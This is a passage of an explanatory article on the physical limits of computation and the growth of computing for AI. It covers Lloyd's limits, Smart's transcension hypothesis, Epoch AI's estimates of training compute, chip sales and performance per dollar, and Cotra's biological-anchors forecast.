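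Lloyd also considered the same kilogram as ordinary matter storing a bit on every atomic nucleus, and as a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10^−27 meters.

| One kilogram as | Bits | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, one bit per nucleus | 10^25 | 10^40 |
| Radiation in one liter | 2.1 × 10^31 | 5.4 × 10^50 |
| Black hole | 3.8 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^50 |

Jordan's systems could in theory exceed the limit on computing speed, while *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity makes this limit stricter, by a factor of a thousand for parallel computations and a billion for serial ones.

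Lloyd's estimate is still good enough to test Vopson's forecasts. Radiation with Earth's mass and volume could hold about 8 × 10^55 bits, roughly 800,000 times the number of atoms in Earth, so it is not physically impossible for the number of bits to reach the number of atoms. But if Vopson's room-temperature bits made up half of Earth's mass, there would be 9 × 10^61 of them, about a million times Lloyd's estimate for the whole planet. At 20 percent annual growth, the data would reach Lloyd's limit after 420 years, 75 years before the date Vopson gave for it to reach half of Earth's mass.

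### Smart's STEM compression

Smart argues that intelligence tends to use less and less space, time, energy and matter for each computation, a trend he calls "STEM compression" after their initials. *The transcension hypothesis* (Smart, 2012), published in *Acta Astronautica*, extends this trend to every advanced civilization in the universe. He proposes that each one will move into ever smaller and denser computers and end up in something like a black hole, which would explain why nobody has heard from any of them.

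The evidence for STEM compression comes partly from computing, where each generation of chips has computed more with fewer resources, and partly from cosmic history. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson measures a system's complexity by the power flowing through each kilogram of it. The figure is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body and 15 for a human brain, and it is far higher for computer chips. The values rise when systems are placed in order of first appearance, from galaxies to technology. *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (Vidal 2008) treats Moore's law as the latest part of this cosmic trend, which has recently been faster than exponential by Chaisson's measure. Vidal is sympathetic to Smart but presents STEM compression as a hypothesis.

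The computing evidence is real but covers only some of the four quantities. Computations per unit of energy grew for decades, though more slowly after 2000. Components became smaller and faster, but the matter in them did not get denser. Chips are still mostly silicon, which has the same density as in 1971, 2.3 grams per cubic centimeter. Miniaturization packs more transistors into that silicon but has to stop at the size of atoms. A computer denser than that would need something like the matter in an atomic nucleus, and no trend in computing shows how to build one. To become a black hole, Earth would have to shrink to a ball with a radius of nine millimeters.

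Chaisson's measure is weaker support because it tracks power per kilogram rather than computation per joule. It rises when a chip runs hotter, even if the chip computes no more. A car engine that weighs 150 kilograms and delivers 100 kilowatts scores more than forty times as high as a human brain. The curve also depends on which systems Chaisson chooses to include, a problem it shares with Kurzweil's chart of milestones in evolution and history.

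Smart cites Lloyd, whose numbers only partly support the idea that a black hole is the best computer. Compressing a kilogram of matter into a black hole doesn't increase its operations per second, and it reduces its memory from 10^31 bits to fewer than 10^17. Lloyd also estimated that it would evaporate within about 10^−19 seconds. The black hole's advantage is that signals travel a shorter distance, which helps with computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. A larger machine is better suited to parallel work.

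Smart's case is stronger for larger masses. The number of bits a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, while the number that radiation at a fixed density can hold grows in proportion to its mass. Above roughly 6 × 10^14 kilograms, the mass of an asteroid about seven kilometers across, the black hole can hold more. A black hole with Earth's mass could hold about 10^66 bits, ten billion times more than the same mass of radiation in Earth's volume. But Lloyd left open whether anyone could program a black hole or read the results, since the answer depends on a theory of quantum gravity that physicists don't yet have.

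Smart proposes two main astronomical tests:

- Radio and television signals leaking from a young civilization should always stop once it develops intelligence beyond biology. Later, visible evidence of its planets should disappear as well.
- Older civilizations should be concentrated in an inner ring of the part of the galaxy that can support life. Astronomers should therefore find fewer planets with signs of life there than farther out.

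Astronomers can't carry out either test yet. The first requires finding a civilization and then watching it go silent, and nobody has found one. The second requires surveying signs of life across thousands of light-years. A shortage of living planets in the inner galaxy would have a simpler explanation, because stars are closer together there and nearby supernovae are more frequent. Neither test would show that the trend in computers on Earth continues to black-hole density, since civilizations could fall silent for many other reasons.

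Little published criticism addresses Smart's hypothesis specifically. His own foundation calls the study of accelerating change "still largely overlooked", so this probably reflects a lack of attention more than agreement. The hypothesis does face an older objection from the astronomer Michael Hart, who argued in 1975 that any explanation for the absence of aliens based on their behavior must hold for every civilization at all times, because a single exception could spread across the galaxy. Smart accepts this requirement and claims that civilizations "invariably" leave. He describes those that resist as developmental failures and expects them to be very rare, by analogy with the growth of living things. But biologists can observe many embryos, while Smart has only one civilization to study, and it hasn't reached the stage in question.

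### From a limit to a date

A physical limit shows how far growth could go, but the date of reaching it also depends on the growth rate, which can't be derived from the limit itself. Lloyd put the gap between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop at forty powers of ten, or 133 doublings. These would take 200 years at 18 months each, 266 years at two years each, and about 490 years at 3.7 years each, the doubling time Coyle and Hampton found for the computing power per dollar of graphics chips after 2015. Lloyd gave 250 years but called it "highly unlikely" that anyone could extrapolate Moore's law that far.

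Growth can also stop long before it reaches a fundamental limit. Heat stalled processor clock speeds in 2004, at nearly four billion cycles a second. Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter, about 10^15 operations per bit per second, is about 250,000 times higher, so anyone using it as a forecast would have expected another 18 doublings.

The most distant limit comes from the expansion of the universe. Distant galaxies are moving away ever faster, so a civilization can collect only a finite amount of energy. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) put this at about 3.5 × 10^67 joules. They divide it by the minimum energy per bit at the lowest temperature the universe will reach, which gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits processed over the entire future. By coincidence, this is close to the number of operations the universe has performed so far, which Lloyd (2002) calculated as roughly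 10^120 in *Computational capacity of the universe*.

Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years. That figure matches 399 doublings of 18 months each, starting from a single bit. Hilbert and López estimated that the world's general-purpose computers carried out about 2 × 10^26 instructions in 2007. Starting from that number instead of a single bit, the same rate of doubling would reach the limit in about 470 years.

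Growth could not last the 600 years that Smart treats as a rough timetable. Nothing travels faster than light, so in 600 years a civilization could reach only the few million stars within 600 light-years. Collecting the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation would take billions of years.

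## Computing capacity for AI since 2010

Since 2010, the computing power that developers use to train AI models has grown faster than hardware has improved. Chips got faster and cheaper, but companies also bought far more of them and ran them for longer. Projections of AI computing therefore depend partly on how much companies will spend.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

The best-known early projection is *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of the AI company OpenAI. They estimated how many operations the largest training runs used, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing system. The number had grown more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. It would have grown about sevenfold if it had doubled every two years, the rate given by Moore's law.

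The 3.4-month doubling time did not last. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. The highest figure Our World in Data listed for any model in December 2026 was about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September. The computation used in the largest runs grew about 5,900-fold in just under nine years, doubling every 8.5 months. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would have been about 500,000 times larger than GPT-6 Astra's.

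Cost alone ruled out continued doubling every 3.4 months, which amounts to 11.5-fold growth a year. Even if computing became 40 percent more cost-effective annually, the cost of the largest training run would rise about eightfold each year. At that rate, a $10 million run in 2018 would be followed by one costing about $200 trillion in 2026, more than the world's annual economic output.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, several of whom founded Epoch AI, repeated the exercise with 123 models in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterward. The later rate is equivalent to fourfold growth a year, almost the same as the 4.3-fold that Our World in Data gives for notable models since 2010.

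### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Developers rarely publish how much computing they use, so Epoch AI works it out from other information. For a language model of the usual design, the number of training operations is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the values that the model adjusts as it learns, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. If N or D is unknown, researchers can multiply the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the chips probably reached.

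Both methods need facts that leading developers increasingly withhold. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training compute, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold. Compounded over six years, the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 11.

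The latest part of this trend is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. GPT-6 Astra took less than twice as many 14 months later, when fivefold annual growth would have given 6.5 times as many. Either the largest training runs are growing more slowly than before, or there has been a larger run that Epoch AI has not estimated.

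To estimate chip sales, Epoch AI starts from company accounts. It divides a company's revenue from each type of chip by an estimated price, then uses the chip's specifications to convert the number sold into H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion worth of its B300 chip. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 461,000 and 638,000. Each counts as 2.53 H100s, so the quarter's B300 sales come to 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

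The estimates for other makers are weaker. Epoch AI calls its intervals for Huawei "relatively unprincipled" and gives none for Amazon. In January 2026 the data set put sales of Amazon's Trainium2 chip at 125,000 for the first quarter of 2024, but the spending in a later Epoch AI analysis implies only about 14,000. Such revisions barely affect the world total, because Nvidia's chips supply most of it, but they matter for estimates of Amazon's capacity.

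Chips that have been sold may not be in service yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to go into service, or 12 million if they take six.

Analysts can also estimate computing capacity from the power capacity of data centers. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, using the power needs of the chips OpenAI probably had. These estimates are consistent with media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Spread over the computing capacity it had during the year, that spending comes to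 roughly $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a plausible rental price.

Epoch AI also tracks individual data centers through building permits and satellite images. Cooling equipment is visible from above and can be used to estimate roughly how much power a site can use. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so outsiders can already see part of the next two years' growth.

Anyone can download Epoch AI's data, which makes its work easier to check than IDC's figures for the world's data, but few outsiders have re-analyzed it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) is the closest academic study, and two of its authors worked at Epoch AI.

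### Additions and total capacity

The table converts the main estimates to the same units.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |
| Speed of AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Largest single data center | Since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2023 | About 6-fold | 5 months |
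| Same | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Performance per dollar of chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49-fold | 21 months |

Epoch AI had earlier fitted a single exponential to quarterly chip sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.7 to 4.1). This is consistent with the newer figures, since one year of sixfold growth and two of 2.5-fold growth average 3.3-fold a year. But the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after ChatGPT's release, makes the single trend too steep for the years since. Growth may have slowed further after 2024, although Epoch AI found that this slowdown was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

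These rates describe the capacity added each quarter, but the total in use can grow faster for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025 and that the year's additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. With 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, these estimates imply about 6.7 million a year earlier and 1.7 million at the end of 2023. If additions then grow 2.5-fold a year and nobody retires any chips, the total grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. In that case, projecting the 2025 tripling forward would overstate growth, because the tripling was an aftereffect of the 2023 surge.

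### Performance per dollar, weighted by spending

Most of the price trends in the previous sections follow the best machine or a selection of notable ones. Epoch AI instead measures what buyers got for their money in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

The average covers 24 kinds of chip, each weighted by its share of total spending. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers processed, so a chip doesn't rate twice as high merely because it handles numbers half as long. Prices are in 2025 dollars.

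Performance per dollar grew by 49 percent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 37 percent is just inside that interval, so the two don't clearly conflict. Growth was very uneven, at 6 percent a year until mid-2024, after which average performance per dollar roughly doubled within a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

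Google's TPU v6e, which arrived in the third quarter of 2024, offered more than six times the performance per dollar of the H100, and no chip in the data had beaten it by the end of 2025. A series that tracked only the best chip would therefore jump in 2024 and then stay flat, during the period when the spending-weighted average rose fastest.

Weighting by spending can distort the average because Epoch AI prices chips in two different ways. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what they cost to obtain, since the companies design them mainly for their own data centers. It prices Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes a large profit margin. A shift in spending from Nvidia to Google would therefore raise the average even if neither company's chips improved.

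Export rules also affect the improvement in performance per dollar. In 2024 customers spent about $12 billion on the H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened so that it could be sold in China. The H20 has about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, and its sales nearly stopped during 2025. Leaving it out of both years reduces the improvement in 2025 from 91 to about 82 percent.

### More spending or cheaper chips

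The computing power that companies buy equals their spending multiplied by performance per dollar. If purchases grow 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must be growing by

2.5 / 1.49 = 1.68

or about 68 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, spending supplies 57 percent of the growth and cheaper computing 43 percent. The result fits the capital spending of the largest cloud companies, which has been rising by about 70 percent a year, though that also pays for buildings and power equipment.

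However, the two rates cover different periods. The price trend includes 2023 and ends in 2025, while the trend in additions begins in 2024 and runs into 2026. Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures allow a comparison over matching years.

| Change | Spending | Performance per dollar | Computing power bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 3.1-fold | 1.23-fold | 3.8-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.1-fold |

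Spending accounted for about 85 percent of the growth in AI computing capacity in 2024 but 43 percent in 2025. Because this share is not stable, a forecast that assumes a fixed one averages out the effect of a new chip generation.

The 3.1-fold growth for 2025 is also higher than the 2.7-fold that Epoch AI reports elsewhere, because the two figures rate Nvidia's GB300 differently. The GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as the GB200 on 4-bit numbers but no faster on 8-bit ones. The price series uses the 4-bit speed, whereas the sales data give the two chips the same rating. Rating the GB300 by its 8-bit speed lowers the growth for 2025 to 2.7-fold and the three-year price trend from 49 to about 40 percent a year. At that rate, 2.5-fold annual growth in additions implies that spending grows 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

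Most of the performance growth in Pilz and colleagues' data on about 500 AI supercomputers came from higher spending. Performance doubled every nine months and hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar rose only 26 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year and its cost 3.5-fold, so spending accounts for more than three-quarters of that growth too.

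### Money, power and chips

Spending on AI can't keep growing this fast for long. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 percent of US output and almost 1 percent of the world's. At 70 percent growth a year, it would exceed the present output of the whole world in under nine years. Companies may reach a financial limit much sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to cover the difference with loans, money from new investors or savings.

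If companies spent the same amount every year and the price of computing power kept falling at its recent rate, the amount of computing power they added each year would still rise by 40 to 50 percent annually. Total capacity would keep growing, but yearly additions would double about every two years instead of every nine months.

The leading developers can expand their computing faster than the world total for a few more years by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. In its illustration, they start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing each year while the world's only triples, which gives them about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing can't grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing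 rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

An H100 running at a third of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 800 million hours to perform the operations used to train GPT-6 Astra. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could together do this work in less than two days. Individual training runs can therefore keep growing faster than total capacity for several years, if developers are willing to take chips away from other work.

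Power demand grows more slowly than computing capacity because each generation of chips uses power more efficiently. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the demand of the chips sold by January 2026 at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. If capacity grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves by 40 percent each year, demand will reach roughly 100 gigawatts by 2030, or a fifth of average US electricity use. Companies could spread that demand over many countries, but they would have to start building the power plants well before 2030.

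Plans for individual sites already suggest slower growth. The largest known AI data center in November 2026 was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a doubling time of about 11 months, compared with seven months since 2024, though a company could still announce a larger site.

The supply of AI chips has grown quickly, but not quickly enough to meet demand. The computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled between Broadcom's second and third fiscal quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Yet the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI's price trend uses purchase prices, so it could show steady improvement even while companies that rent chips pay more.

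### Arithmetic speed and useful output

H100-equivalents measure chips' capacity for arithmetic. This works reasonably well for training, but running a finished model (inference) also depends on memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains why.

1. The model first reads the whole prompt at once. The chips do a great deal of arithmetic on data they have already loaded, so arithmetic speed sets the pace.
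2. The model then writes its reply one token at a time. For each token the chips must load the model's parameters from memory again, along with a stored record of the conversation, and memory speed usually sets the pace.
3. Arithmetic and loading can overlap, so the total time is roughly whichever takes longer.

Epoch AI applied this to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so loading them takes 0.87 milliseconds per token. Everyone using the rack shares that loading time. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, the bottleneck shifts from memory to arithmetic when about 870 people use the rack at once.

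Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs and found that the chips reached 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30 percent of their peak memory speed. At those speeds, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second from prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, or one-fortieth as many, from prompts of 128,000.

Arithmetic speed can greatly understate how useful a chip is. On that measure, Epoch AI counts the H20 as 0.15 of an H100 in its sales data, but the H20 has faster memory, so it can be just as good at generating replies.

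*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that combines arithmetic speed with memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents, whose long tasks require long prompts, grew 4.6-fold in one year, a doubling time of about five and a half months. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit arithmetic, a doubling time of almost nine months.

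Six months earlier, Epoch AI had expected inference capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for both short and long prompts. That model did not account separately for communication between chips, which may explain part of the gap between 3.4-fold and 4.6-fold, since newer systems link many more chips closely together. The 4.6-fold figure is good evidence that arithmetic speed understated that year's progress, but it isn't yet a trend to extrapolate, because it covers only one year, in which buyers moved to a new generation of these systems.

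### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

Hardware prices entered AI forecasting most explicitly in a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to estimate when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The forecast has two sides. The first is the amount of computation needed, which Cotra estimated from several biological comparisons, or "anchors". These range from about 10^24 operations, for what one human brain does while growing up, to about 10^41, for all of evolution. The second is the computation a developer could afford in a given year:

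affordable computation = spending × operations per dollar × gains from better algorithms

The forecast date is when the affordable amount of computing exceeds the amount required. Because the requirement is so uncertain, Cotra estimated the probability of reaching that point by each year, with a 50 percent chance by about 2050.

Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years (32 percent growth a year) before leveling off later in the century. This was much more cautious than Kurzweil's formula, which by 2023 had a doubling time of 11 months. The table compares Cotra's three growth assumptions with later estimates.

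| Factor | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | Every 1.7 years, 2023–2025 |
| Largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then doubling every two years | About $1.6 billion, GPT-6 Astra, 2026 |
| Computation needed for a fixed result | Halving every two to three years | Every eight months |

The cost of GPT-6 Astra is a rough estimate based on 800 million H100-hours at $2 each. The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and co-authors compared language models released between 2012 and 2023.

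The hardware assumption has held up fairly well, though the assumed pace was somewhat too slow by Epoch AI's measure and too fast by Coyle and Hampton's figure of 3.7 years for graphics chips. The spending assumption was also close. The assumed progress in algorithms was much too slow.

To compare the effects of the two growth errors, suppose the required computation is ten billion times what a developer can afford today. At Cotra's growth rates, with a doubling time of 2.5 years for algorithmic efficiency, closing the gap takes about 26 years. Changing only the hardware doubling time to 1.7 years shortens this to 22 years. Changing only the algorithmic doubling time to eight months instead shortens it to 14. In 2022, Cotra moved the median forecast to 2040. A better hardware curve would have improved the original forecast only slightly, and both growth errors are small compared with the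 differences between the anchors, which span 17 powers of ten.

### Exponential computing and linear gains

More computing doesn't produce proportionally better results. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso measured this in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They gathered historical data on computer chess, computer Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in these fields, but each equal step in performance took a multiplication of computing power. In symbols,

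P = a + b × log₂ C

where P is performance, C is computing power, and a and b are constants. If C doubles every T years, P rises by b/T each year, which is a straight line. Exponential growth in computing buys steady progress, and progress slows if the exponential does.

The philosopher David Thorstad used this result in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to dispute the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they far surpass humans. Thorstad argued that if exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains, computing would have to grow faster than exponentially for self-improvement to accelerate. Thorstad also noted that maintaining the pace of Moore's law has required more and more researchers.

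Some evidence from AI fits the formula. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, while computing for AI grew exponentially. If training compute grew only as fast as chips get cheaper, 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, the gains from computing would slow to about a quarter of their former pace.

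But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly in rating, but its odds against an unchanging opponent grow exponentially. AI progress likewise looks linear on the Epoch index but exponential on METR's measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete. Thompson and co-authors' result holds for the scales they used, but the same progress could look exponential on a different scale.

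AI can also suddenly become more useful as its scores rise steadily. Epoch AI found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April. The capabilities index would normally rise by about five points in that time. Some of the increase may be due to mathematicians being more open about using AI, but 6 percent of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

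The larger problem for Thorstad's use of the result is that computing isn't the only thing improving. The capabilities index rose 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering, compared with 14 for the frontier since reasoning models appeared. The change came from a new way of training and running models, without a matching jump in the growth of training compute. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance fell about 13-fold a year over three years. Cheaper chips account for roughly 1.5-fold of that, and better software and lower prices account for the remaining factor of almost nine.

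Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, then scored 174 on the index, above even the faster trend. One model is too little evidence of another acceleration. The self-improvement that Thorstad doubts would require AI systems to do AI research largely by themselves, and in October Epoch AI tested that ability and found that they could not yet do so. Thorstad's argument is still a good reason not to expect acceleration from more computing alone. It is much weaker as a forecast of AI progress, because so much of the recent improvement came from sources other than more computing.
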